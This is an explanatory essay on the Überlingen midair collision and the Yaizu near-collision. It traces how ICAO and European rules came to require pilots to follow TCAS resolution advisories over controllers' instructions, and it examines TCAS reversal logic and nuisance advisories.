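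The controller then added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. The crew was already below that height, so descending seemed even more sensible. But the Boeing had by then descended to about 35,600 feet. The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

The Tu-154's flight manual also favoured following the controller. It treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. Elsewhere the manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an RA, so the captain did break one of its instructions, but he had only a few seconds to reconcile the two passages.

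His training had not prepared him for this, because the airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS. The crew had learned about the system in a classroom and from practical instruction in a parked aircraft. According to the airline, none of the pilots on this flight had ever experienced a TCAS event. Russia didn't require the system on domestic flights, and the captain had made only four international flights with it in the first half of 2002.

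The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before, which probably helped him respond within two seconds. But their exercises had never included a controller giving the opposite order, and they didn't face one that night. Their prompt response is good evidence that pilots can learn to follow an RA, but weak evidence of what they would have done in the other cockpit.

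The Boeing's captain could hear the controller telling the Tu-154 to descend because both crews were on the same frequency. In principle, he could have worked out that both aircraft were about to descend. But his own RA began during the last second of the controller's message, and he was alone at the controls. The BFU thinks he probably never took in what the message meant for him.

### Warnings inside the Tu-154's cockpit

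The crew had several signs that the descent was a mistake. The copilot twice brought up the order to climb. The navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, which should have been a reason not to descend. The needle showing vertical speed was probably in the red arc from the RA until the collision.

None of this changed the captain's mind. He had decided without consulting anyone, and the BFU suggests that his manner may have discouraged the others from objecting. The copilot, who seems to have understood TCAS best, had no official role on the flight and didn't press the point. An ordinary crew of two might have handled the disagreement differently, though there is no way to tell from the recording.

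The controller made matters worse by giving the Boeing's position as "2 o'clock" (ahead and to the right) when it was at 10 o'clock (ahead and to the left). The captain seems to have searched the wrong side of the sky. Nine seconds before the collision he asked where the other aircraft was, and the copilot told him it was on the left.

One theory is that the mistake made the crew think they were dealing with a third aircraft, which TCAS wasn't showing. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* says that a researcher in Bielefeld proposed this soon after the accident and considers it confirmed by the official report. The BFU's report supports only part of the theory. It found that the wrong position confused the crew and misdirected the captain's search, but it quotes nobody mentioning a third aircraft. The mistake also came about 16 seconds after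 the RA, when the captain had already decided to keep descending, so it can't explain that decision, though it can help explain why he didn't change his mind.

The TCAS display is another weak explanation. TCAS was added to both aircraft after they were built, and the traffic picture had to fit inside a small instrument that also showed vertical speed. The BFU considered symbols and height figures easier to overlook on such a display, which may have made the Boeing's descent harder to notice. But the Tu-154's crew had picked out the Boeing early, had read its relative height correctly, and had heard and understood the TCAS order to climb.

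### What the controller did not know

The controller in Zurich did not know that either crew had received an RA. He received no automatic message, and the Tu-154's crew never reported theirs. The Boeing's crew reported their RA 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the frequency was free, but the controller didn't hear them. Both pilots had begun speaking at once, and an Airbus crew was calling him on another frequency at the same time.

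The controller was doing the work of several people. A second controller was on duty that night but had gone to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes before the collision. Controllers did this unofficially on quiet nights, and management had known about it for years. His assistant was not qualified to direct aircraft.

The controller thought he could manage the traffic, and on most nights he probably could have. Then a delayed Airbus A320 arrived, bound for Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. To guide it, he had to roll his chair back and forth to a second workstation, which used a different frequency and showed radar at a different scale. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other and sometimes spoke over them.

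Technicians were also changing the centre's computer systems that night, and the work had removed two safeguards, including a visual warning on the radar screen when two aircraft were on course to come too close. The controller didn't know that this warning was off. It would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible warning still sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. By then the controller had already given his first order, so the warning could only have alerted him to the urgency of the situation.

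The second was the main telephone system, which the technicians had switched off with his consent. The backup line turned out to be faulty. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and these attempts took up much of the time in which he might have noticed the other two aircraft.

The failure also kept a warning from reaching him. A warning system at a control centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, detected the conflict more than two minutes before the collision, and the controllers there tried eleven times to call Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller in charge, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU did not fault them for not broadcasting. It doubted that a broadcast would have helped, since it was unclear whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

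The main telephones came back 55 seconds before the collision, and four calls arrived in that time. The controller answered none of them. Nobody had told him the system was working again, and he was occupied with the conflict and then with the Airbus.

Other people in the room might have helped the controller. They included several technicians, a system manager, and an expert whose job that night was to coordinate between technicians and controllers. The controller did not know why the manager and the expert were there, or that a mobile phone was available at the supervisor's desk.

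The controller would have had to order the descent by 21:33:49, a minute before he did, to keep the aircraft properly separated. He acted as soon as he saw the conflict. When he then saw the Tu-154 start down, he naturally concluded from what he knew that he had solved the problem, and he rolled back to the other workstation to deal with the Airbus.

Hearing the Boeing's report would probably not have helped the controller prevent the collision. It came only 13 seconds before impact, and the BFU doubted that he could have worked out a new instruction in time. An automatic message at the moment of the RAs would have given him a better chance, because it would have reached him seven seconds before he repeated his order. If he had noticed and understood it in that time and kept quiet, the discussion in the Tu-154's cockpit might have continued, though this is speculative. The earlier warnings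 mattered much more, because with two minutes' notice he could have separated the aircraft with a routine instruction, and TCAS would never have issued an RA.

### How the investigators divided the causes

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed too late that the aircraft were getting too close, and ordered the descent when he could no longer keep them properly separated. The Tu-154's crew followed that order and kept descending after TCAS told them to climb.

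It also named three systemic causes:

- Aviation authorities had not integrated TCAS properly into the wider system. The international rules, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory.
- The Swiss company's management did not make sure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night.
- For years, the same management had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

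The first of these puts part of the responsibility for the captain's decision on the people who wrote his instructions. The other two similarly put part of the responsibility for the controller's actions on others.

Appendix 10 of the report contains deviating statements from states that took part in the investigation. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the Swiss company's organisation and less on individuals. Russia argued that the Tu-154's crew could not have followed the RA, because they were already descending and the controller had reported traffic above them. This is hard to accept, because the recorded data show that the Tu-154 had barely left 36,000 feet when the RA came, and that the controller mentioned traffic at that height only later. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have prevented the collision, because they could hear the controller's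 orders.

Switzerland pointed out that the Tu-154 had descended below the 35,000 feet the controller had assigned. At impact it was 110 feet too low and still descending. Levelling off in time might have turned the collision into an extremely close miss, but that margin is too small to design a procedure around.

EUROCONTROL commissioned a second review of the evidence from Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) compared the official causes with the 19 safety recommendations. Most recommendations matched a listed cause. Some of the others dealt with difficulties in the investigation, such as the lack of sound recordings from the control room. But two recommendations about the safety of the control centre, one on planning maintenance work and the other on backup telephones, matched none of the causes.

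Johnson suspected that the investigators had recognised these problems without fully analysing how they contributed to the accident. The official timeline begins less than 14 minutes before the collision and concentrates on the two cockpits. He extended it back to the start of the controllers' shift, almost four hours before, but found that even this was too late to include the important decisions about the technical work. For each event, he asked whether the accident would still have happened without it.

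This led him to put more weight on how the company had prepared for the night. The technical work removed the controller's usual support and made mistakes more likely, and the official report barely covered how to assess such risks beforehand. He concluded that the company's written safety principles were sound, but that it had too few people and too little experience to apply them. It had also missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the events before the collision.

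The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The BFU also found that nobody had assessed the risks of the technical work, and that the company's safety department hadn't known about it. But it judged the reduced radar system good enough for safe operation, and left the missing assessment out of its list of causes. Johnson's reading seems to better explain why the controller noticed the conflict so late. It explains less about the final 36 seconds, when the Tu-154's crew had two opposite orders and no clear rule for choosing between them.

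## The rule that the advisory outranks the controller

By July 2002, regulators, airlines and manufacturers had written more than a dozen texts on how pilots should respond to an RA. Several called for pilots to follow the RA when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, as it did for the Tu-154's captain over Überlingen. But the clearest texts were only guidance, and those with the most authority left the decision to the pilot.

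### What pilots could read before the collision

ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. They also explained how to return to a controller's clearance after an RA, so ICAO evidently expected pilots to leave their clearances at times. But they did not explain what a pilot should do if a controller ordered the opposite of an RA. The BFU concluded that pilots should never have been free to use their own judgement about an RA, because TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it.

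The other texts differed in both wording and force:

| Text | Kind of text | What a pilot with an RA should do |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air (Annex 2) | International standard | Take whatever action best averts a collision, including one based on an RA |
| ICAO technical annex (Annex 10) | Guidance attached to specifications | Avoid manoeuvring opposite to the RA |
| ICAO training objectives, 1997 | Guidance | Follow the RA if a controller's instruction conflicts with it |
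| Leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, 1998 | Guidance | Follow the RA if a controller's instruction conflicts with it |
| German aeronautical handbook, 2000 | National guidance | Follow the RA unless the other aircraft is in sight and no change of path is needed, and never do the opposite |
| FAA circular, 2001 | Guidance | Respond at once, unless this is unsafe or the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear |
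| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Training material | Treat TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but follow an RA without delay |

By 1997 ICAO had given a clear answer, but in training material. Its warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was also clear, but it appeared among technical specifications, which the BFU considered a poor place for it. Pilots usually see such material only through their airline's manuals and courses.

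The manufacturer's word "backup" also caused trouble, because it can mean something that people use only when the main system has failed, and a controller who is giving instructions doesn't seem to have failed. One passage in the Tu-154's manual came close to this reading by presenting TCAS as an aid for crews who had lost contact with the controller.

The two crews over Überlingen had also trained from different texts. The Boeing's operator based its course on the FAA's guidance, which the BFU judged clear and unambiguous, while the Tu-154's crew had used the manufacturer's guide.

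Even several of the better texts let pilots disregard an RA if they could see the other aircraft. This was a weakness because pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's height or how fast it is approaching at high altitude and at night. Both crews over Überlingen had the other aircraft in sight before the collision.

### The same pattern over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided off the coast near Yaizu, southwest of Tokyo. A Boeing 747 with 427 people on board was climbing out of Tokyo, and a DC-10 with 250 was cruising toward the city at 37,000 feet. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the encounter in a July 2002 report.

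A trainee controller and the supervisor beside him had forgotten the DC-10. They remembered it only when an alert appeared on their radar screen, 56 seconds before the aircraft were closest. The alert came that late because the 747 had just turned toward the DC-10's path. The trainee meant to send the DC-10 down to 35,000 feet but used the 747's flight number. While the 747's crew were reading the instruction back, their TCAS announced "climb, climb, climb", which can be heard in the recording of their reply. The DC-10's crew had received an RA to descend one second earlier and followed it, but the 747's captain also kept descending, despite his aircraft's RA to climb.

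He later gave the investigators several reasons:

- He assumed that the controller could see the whole traffic situation and wanted the 747 to pass underneath.
- He had already cut the engines to idle and begun to descend, and he feared that pulling up with so little thrust would stall the aircraft.
- He could see the DC-10, which seemed to be flying level.

The DC-10 was about to descend, but the arrow marking its descent did not appear on his traffic display until 19 seconds after the RA.

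EUROCONTROL's bulletin "Follow the RA!" (2002) evidently describes the same encounter, without naming the airline. It adds that the airline's procedures at the time gave manoeuvres based on sight precedence over RAs. If so, the captain did not break company rules by relying on what he saw.

The controllers could not correct the mistake by radio. They twice told the DC-10 to turn and got no answer. The supervisor then told "Japan Air 957" to descend, but no such flight was in the area, and finally told the 747 to climb, again without an answer. The Investigation Commission counted six radio messages between the alert and the closest approach, all of which either involved an error or failed to get through. The DC-10's crew did not report their RA until about ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other.

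In the last seconds, the 747's captain pushed the nose down hard. People and trolleys hit the cabin ceiling, and 100 people on board were injured, nine of them seriously. By then the DC-10 had descended about 1,300 feet, so it would have passed well below if the 747 had just stayed at 37,000 feet.

Accounts disagree about how close the two aircraft came. An early FlightGlobal report by Jeziorski gave a distance of 10 metres, which matches the captain's written estimate, but the captain was estimating only the vertical distance. Four minutes after the encounter, his crew had told the controllers that the vertical gap was perhaps 100 or 200 feet (30 to 60 metres). The Aviation Safety Network, which drew on official investigation data, gives 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally, or about 107 to 176 metres in a straight line. These figures deserve more trust than 10 metres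 because the investigators had radar and TCAS recordings, while the captain had only glimpsed an aircraft filling his window.

As at Überlingen, the captain continued a descent the controller had ordered, while the other crew followed their own RA. But this encounter took place in daylight, between two crews of the same airline, and the 747's crew had spotted the DC-10's contrail from about 40 nautical miles. Darkness and the Tu-154's manual therefore can't fully explain what happened over Überlingen.

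Japanese police suspected the captain and the two controllers of negligence, but prosecutors charged only the controllers. An appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010.

### How the advice became an obligation

The Investigation Commission completed its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It asked ICAO to state in its operating procedures that pilots must comply with RAs, and to explain the danger of doing the opposite.

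EUROCONTROL's bulletin appeared the same month. Its staff had begun preparing it before the collision and already had other cases of pilots who obeyed a controller against an RA. In one, a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were flying toward each other at about 7,000 feet. The 737's crew received an RA to climb but obeyed the controller's order to descend. The ATR's crew, who were following their RA to descend, then received a stronger RA that took them into conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. If the 737's crew had followed their RA, each aircraft would have needed to change altitude by only about 300 feet.

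In another case, both crews followed RAs that contradicted their controllers' instructions, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart vertically. These cases show that the Japanese encounter and the Überlingen collision were not isolated, but EUROCONTROL chose them to persuade pilots, so they can't be used to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

EUROCONTROL also gave a technical reason for preferring the RA. Controllers' radar typically updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed height in steps of 100 feet, and the displayed height of a climbing or descending aircraft could lag by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updates every second and can receive heights in steps of 25 feet. This is a good reason to prefer TCAS on height, the measurement that matters most in the final half-minute, but TCAS has no information about the clearances each crew has received, which the controller knows.

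In a letter dated 30 August 2002, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO's secretary general asked member states to make sure that pilots follow RAs and never manoeuvre against them, even if a controller gives a conflicting instruction, because the controller may not know about the RA. He attached the training objectives from 1997, which is probably why the BFU lists the letter among the texts published before the collision.

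The letter did not yet change any rule. It quoted the old rules of the air with approval, as recognizing that TCAS helps a pilot choose the best course of action. States therefore received a firm instruction along with the same wording that had made the earlier position unclear.

On 1 October 2002, while still investigating, the BFU asked ICAO in Safety Recommendation 18/2002 to require pilots to follow an RA whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after it. The word "before" was important because over Japan and over Überlingen the controller had spoken first, and the captain had already committed to the instruction when the RA came.

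ICAO changed its operating procedures in November 2003, 16 months after the collision and almost three years after the near-collision in Japan. Pilots now had to follow an RA even if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and they could not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. In its final report of May 2004, the BFU asked ICAO for uniform and unambiguous rules, better training, and a way to send RAs to controllers automatically. Pilots have needed reminding since then, and the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) gave "follow the RA" as the most important lesson of the Japanese case.

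### The present rule

In Europe the precedence rule is now law, as section 11014 of the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA). Britain kept the section after leaving the European Union, and the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the British Civil Aviation Authority, lists eight duties for a pilot who receives an RA:

| Clause | Duty |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Follow the RA immediately, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft |
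| (b)(2) | Follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre |
| (b)(3) | Do not manoeuvre in the opposite sense |
| (b)(4) | Tell the controller, as soon as workload permits, about any RA that requires leaving the current instruction or clearance |
| (b)(5) | Comply promptly if the RA changes |
| (b)(6) | Change the flight path no more than the RA requires |
| (b)(7) | Return promptly to the controller's instruction or clearance when the conflict is over |
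| (b)(8) | Tell the controller about the return |

Another clause requires crews to fly with RAs switched on unless an abnormal procedure calls for TAs alone or the aircraft's performance is restricted.

The second duty applies whether an instruction comes before or after the RA, so it would have settled the matter for both captains. The rule also has no exception for a pilot who can see the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL gave two good reasons for this. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and seeing an aircraft does not reveal what its crew is about to do.

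The safety exception applies only to the first duty, which is to follow the RA. The ban on opposite manoeuvres has no exception. Two cases in EUROCONTROL's bulletin show why this matters. In each, a Boeing 737 was at 37,000 feet, its highest approved level, when its crew received an RA to climb. One crew decided they couldn't climb and descended instead, toward an aircraft whose crew was correctly descending. The second crew managed to climb only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation the other aircraft was creating. A pilot who can't follow an RA to climb should therefore at least stay level. Likewise, the Japanese captain's fear of a stall may have been a reason not to climb, but it was not a reason to keep descending.

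Some instructions from a controller don't conflict with an RA. Since RAs for airliners are only vertical, a pilot can often turn as the controller asks while climbing or descending as the RA requires. The Japanese investigators calculated that if the DC-10 had followed the instruction to turn that its crew ignored, banking at 25 degrees, it would have crossed about two-thirds of a nautical mile ahead of the 747.

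Cockpit warnings of a stall, the ground or windshear (a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift) rank above an RA. For ground and windshear warnings, the ranking is built into the equipment. According to ICAO's training objectives, TCAS stops its spoken announcements and gives only TAs during these warnings, so the crew doesn't have to choose between the two systems. Stall warnings rank higher because a stalled aircraft cannot follow an order to climb.

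The duty has a weaker legal form in the United States. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), which replaced its 2011 guidance, does not have the force of law. It calls RAs "recommended" manoeuvres and says that the system does not diminish a crew's authority or its responsibility for a safe flight. Airlines may also propose other acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. The 2001 version stated that a crew who do not respond to an RA take responsibility for the safety of the outcome.

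### What the controller must do, and how the controller finds out

Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from any others that its manoeuvre directly affects. Responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges the crew's report that they are back on their clearance, or acknowledges that they are returning to it and gives them a new one.

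ICAO's rules for controllers were nearly the same before 2002, so the reform mostly changed pilots' duties. It left a weakness, because controllers do not have to stop giving instructions until the pilot reports the advisory. Over Überlingen the controller did not hear the Boeing crew's report, and over Japan the report came too late to matter.

The duty also covers only the aircraft whose pilot has reported. In the ATR and 737 case, the ATR's pilot reported his RA at once and in the standard words, yet the controller then repeated his order to the 737 to descend. Today's wording would not clearly forbid that unless the 737's pilot had also reported an RA. A controller who understands TCAS would infer that the second aircraft probably has an opposite RA, but would have to work this out at a very busy moment.

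The Investigation Commission proposed using the Mode S data link to show RAs on controllers' screens automatically, which could inform controllers without anyone having to speak. The BFU noted in 2004 that TCAS equipment already included such a function, called RA downlink, but that nobody had activated it. Some control centres have since begun to display RAs, though this is not generally required.

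RA downlink would help less than it might seem to, because a message sent through a rotating radar has to wait for the next sweep. With Zurich's slow radar, the message might have arrived after the controller had repeated his order. Ground receivers that listen continuously would avoid this delay.

The message also shows what TCAS has ordered, which may differ from what the pilot is doing. With RA downlink, the Zurich controller might have seen an order to climb beside an aircraft descending on the controller's instruction. Under the European rule, seeing the RA on his screen would not have relieved him of his role, because the pilot had reported nothing. He could have kept silent and hoped the crew changed their minds, or told them to follow TCAS. Telling them seems better, but only if he could be sure the message was current, since TCAS can reverse an RA.

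### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist in Bielefeld, objected to making RAs compulsory. He argued that nobody should have to carry out a manoeuvre unless it is known to work, and that TCAS cannot offer this assurance when three aircraft are involved, because a climb that avoids one aircraft may lead toward another. He also thought that the controller's mistake about the Boeing's position may have made the Tu-154's crew believe there was a third aircraft. If so, they would have thought TCAS was ordering them to climb without taking account of an aircraft it had not detected.

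The mistake came too late to explain the captain's decision. Ladkin's objection still deserves an answer as an argument about the rule, because a crew could someday be in the position he describes.

The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but said that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The evidence supports this for judging the other aircraft's movement. The aircraft over Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots, and until the last few seconds neither crew could have recognised by eye how little time was left. Over Japan, a captain misjudged what the DC-10 was doing even though he had it in plain view in daylight.

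Ladkin's standard is also so demanding that the alternatives fail it too. Nobody knew that following the controller's order or flying straight on would work. With half a minute left, a pilot has to choose among manoeuvres that might all fail, so it makes more sense to ask which policy fails least often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that following the RA would end in a collision in 10 of 1,000 dangerous encounters. Pilots who are free to use their judgement might recognise 5 of those 10 bad RAs and escape. But if they also reject 50 sound RAs, and one in five of these rejections ends in a collision, their freedom causes 10 collisions and prevents 5. If they instead recognised 8 bad RAs and rejected only 10 sound ones, it would cause 2 collisions and prevent 8. The case for a compulsory rule therefore depends on how well pilots can tell a bad RA from a good one, as well as on how good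 RAs are on average.

The BFU's reply is less convincing when the pilot has information that TCAS lacks. A pilot may know that the aircraft cannot climb, or may see a glider without a transponder directly above. The safety exception seems to cover both cases, and in both the pilot can level off instead of doing the opposite of the advisory. Coordination is another reason not to do the opposite, even if the pilot's information is as good as the computer's. The ATR's crew met their third aircraft only because the 737's crew had disobeyed.

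That leaves the crew Ladkin had in mind, who suspect a third aircraft because of something they heard on the radio but can't see it on the display or outside. The European rule requires them to follow the RA unless doing so "would jeopardise" the aircraft, and its wording doesn't make clear whether an honest but mistaken belief that it would is enough to excuse them.

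## Wrong, missing and false advisories

A pilot who must follow an RA at once cannot also catch its mistakes. The precedence rule leaves that job to the engineers who design TCAS and the authorities who approve it. They have corrected some serious mistakes, but often years after the first accident.

### The reversal that never came

When both aircraft descended over Überlingen, a reversal could still have separated them. Both carried version 7.0 of TCAS, which could issue reversals. The BFU lists four conditions that had to hold at the same time:

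- The new sense had to give a greater vertical distance at the closest point of approach than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new sense.
- At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first RA.
- At least 4 seconds had to remain before the calculated collision.

The designers added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system.

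The first RAs came 36 seconds before the collision, so the two time limits allowed TCAS to reverse them at any point from 27 to 4 seconds before impact. But a reversal would have sent the Boeing up and the Tu-154 down, so it also required the Tu-154 to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing, which it apparently never was. Adding up the recorded descent rates suggests that it was at most 60 or 70 feet below, though this estimate is rough because the recorded rates lagged behind the true ones.

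The Boeing's captain then obeyed the order to descend faster. The BFU found that this reduced the height difference between the aircraft, which makes sense if the Tu-154 was already slightly lower. By following the rule, the captain spent about the last 20 seconds reducing a separation that might have saved both aircraft.

The ranking of the two units may also have prevented a reversal. Normally only the unit with the lower 24-bit address can start one, and the addresses in the BFU's report show that this was the Tu-154's. If version 7.0 ranked the units as the current version does, the Boeing's unit could not have reversed its advisory, although the Boeing's crew was the one following its advisory.

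The BFU explained why TCAS had conditions for reversing an advisory and concluded that they had not been met. EUROCONTROL later judged the conditions themselves to be deficient. If two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of the same height, version 7.0 could not reverse its advisories, however long this lasted. Both views can be right, because the equipment could have worked as designed even though the design was wrong. EUROCONTROL's view is more useful because the problem recurred, and observers found eight more cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

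EUROCONTROL also counts the near-collision over Japan as an example, but this is questionable because both aircraft carried version 6.04a, and reversals between two TCAS-equipped aircraft were only introduced in version 7.0. The incident shows what can happen without a reversal, but it isn't evidence about the 100-foot condition.

### How version 7.1 repairs it

Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from 2008, checks whether its own aircraft is following the RA. If it isn't, TCAS calculates with the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of assuming that the crew will comply. If both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, and they stay within 100 feet of each other vertically, TCAS reverses the RA of the crew who are obeying, regardless of the address ranking. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA and at least 4 remain before the closest approach.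 The other crew's RA changes to match what they are already doing, for example to "maintain vertical speed, maintain".

Suppose the Boeing had received "climb, climb NOW" 20 seconds before the collision, while descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the captain had reacted within 2.5 seconds and pulled up at a third of a g, the Boeing would have ended about 260 feet higher than when the order came. The Tu-154, descending at 2,000 feet per minute, would have ended about 670 feet lower, and the aircraft would have passed more than 900 feet apart. A later order would have helped less. With only 10 seconds left and the Boeing descending at 2,500 feet per minute, the same response would have separated the aircraft by about 200 feet.

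The repair also strengthens the case for obeying RAs. If the other crew manoeuvres against its RA, version 7.1 gives the crew that obeyed a way to avoid the other aircraft, even if the other crew never complies. It also works if the other aircraft has an older version of TCAS or none. But the crew that obeyed must now abandon an RA they have just followed, and do so in half the time allowed for the first one.

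There is little operational evidence of how well crews manage reversals. The European radar data, which cover 1,242 initial RAs, contain only five. The wording can also mislead. A crew that has belatedly begun to follow a climb order may hear "maintain vertical speed", which now means that they should keep descending. By the time the pilot looks at the instrument, the needle may already be in the red arc. TCAS adds "NOW" to other reversals to convey urgency, but not to this one. ACAS Xa has dropped "maintain vertical speed" and instead announces "climb" or "descend" with "NOW".

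Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all aircraft covered by its mandate from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. In April 2025 the United States still allowed older versions in its airspace.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Pilots sometimes tried to follow an advisory and did the opposite of what it required. In version 7.0, a crew approaching another aircraft's height too fast could hear "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant they should slow their climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet per minute, or level off. The phrase was the same in all these cases, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the pilot had to read the coloured arcs to find out what to do.

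Some pilots increased their vertical speed instead, flying faster toward the aircraft they were supposed to avoid. A EUROCONTROL study found 15 opposite responses to this order in French airspace in 2004 and 2005, counting only cases where it was the first RA of the encounter. EUROCONTROL blames the wording, which did not make clear what manoeuvre was required. A rule that pilots must follow RAs could not have prevented these errors, and stricter enforcement might have made them worse by encouraging pilots to act before reading the instrument.

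The phrase had another drawback. A pilot who slowed a climb to 500 feet per minute was still climbing, and some crews flew through the level the controller had assigned. This often produced another RA, for an aircraft above or below.

Version 7.1 replaced all these orders with "level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. Pilots must level off promptly, without waiting for the next standard flight level. This is sometimes a bigger change than necessary, since slowing the climb might have been enough. The designers accepted this because pilots can carry out the order from the words alone, using a manoeuvre they make on every flight.

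### Orders that nobody needed

Many RAs prove unnecessary. ICAO classes an RA as a nuisance unless, without it, the aircraft would have come within 750 feet vertically and 2 nautical miles horizontally (1.2 below 10,000 feet) at the same moment. This test is generous to TCAS, because it counts an RA as justified even if two aircraft at cruising height would have missed each other by 700 feet vertically and 1.5 nautical miles horizontally.

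The most common cause of RAs is a fast climb or descent toward an assigned level. According to EUROCONTROL, most RAs occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. TCAS doesn't account for the autopilot being about to stop the climb, so it projects the climb through the level above.

Suppose an airliner above 20,000 feet is due to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS projects its path 35 seconds ahead. At 3,000 feet per minute, the airliner climbs 1,750 feet in that time, so it can receive an RA 750 feet before it levels off. At 1,500 feet per minute, it climbs only 875 feet in that time, so it levels off before its projected path reaches the other aircraft's height.

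ICAO therefore recommends that pilots slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet per minute or less in the last 1,000 feet if they know of an aircraft at or approaching an adjacent level. Aircraft can still receive RAs at that rate. If one climbs and another descends toward adjacent levels, each at 1,500 feet per minute, they close at 3,000 feet per minute and can receive RAs when each still has 375 feet to go. Pilots also can't slow down if a controller has ordered a higher vertical speed to keep traffic apart.

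The share of RAs that come from very fast climbs and descents is unclear. EUROCONTROL reports that 17 percent of aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when they received an RA, but it puts the figure at 54 percent for those told to level off. Since 64 percent of initial RAs were orders to level off, the second figure implies an overall share of at least 34 percent. Either the two figures use different bases or one of them is wrong. Both are consistent with the finding that only about 6 percent of aircraft were level at the time.

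Other needless RAs result from a safeguard against sudden manoeuvres. When two aircraft are going to pass at some distance, the value from TCAS's simple time calculation starts to rise again while they are still converging. If TCAS relied on the higher value, it could react too late to a sudden turn, so it keeps the lower value it calculated earlier once the aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles. This safeguard has produced RAs on approaches to parallel runways, where controllers bring aircraft close together on purpose, for aircraft about 600 feet apart vertically and one mile apart horizontally. Some crews had to break off their landings. ACAS Xa does not use this mechanism.

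Needless RAs weaken the rule that pilots must follow RAs, since people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Pilots can't safely ignore only the needless ones because, according to EUROCONTROL, nobody can identify them reliably until the data have been analysed afterward. A pilot doesn't know whether the other crew will level off as instructed. Pilots also get little practice at judging RAs. In the busiest European airspace, an RA occurs about once in 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

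This low rate also limits the damage to trust. A crew that receives a needless RA every few years only has to do half a minute of extra work and make a small change in altitude.

### Collisions that an RA can cause

Following an RA can also cause a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. For instance, an RA might send an aircraft into the path of another that TCAS has not detected. In crowded airspace such as a holding pattern, where aircraft circle at stacked levels waiting to land, one crew's response can bring their aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft, whose crew then receives an RA. EUROCONTROL describes this domino effect as rare, and TCAS can handle several threats at once.

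The usual measure of safety takes these collisions into account:

risk ratio = risk of collision with TCAS / risk of collision without TCAS

A ratio of 0 percent would mean that TCAS prevents every collision, and 100 percent that it makes no difference. The ratio in the European simulations was 4.9 percent, which means that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. This figure includes the collisions that TCAS fails to prevent (the unresolved risk) and those it causes (the induced risk).

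EUROCONTROL doesn't say how the 4.9 percent divides between unresolved and induced collisions. The induced risk cannot be larger than the total, so for every 1,000 collisions that would happen without TCAS, it would cause at most 49 new ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of the 49 were unresolved and 9 were induced. TCAS would then have prevented 960 collisions and caused 9. On these numbers the rule is clearly worth having, but the people in the 9 induced collisions would have been safe without it.

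The 4.9 percent figure also covers only the collision-avoidance logic in modelled encounters, and excludes failures to detect the other aircraft. A 2002 European study gave a more cautious figure. It found that fitting TCAS cuts an individual aircraft's collision risk by a factor of more than three, whatever other aircraft carry, which corresponds to a risk ratio below about 33 percent. EUROCONTROL names pilot response as the most important single influence on the result.

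### No order near the ground

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The jet, a CRJ700 operated by PSA Airlines as flight 5342, was coming in to land and had a working TCAS.

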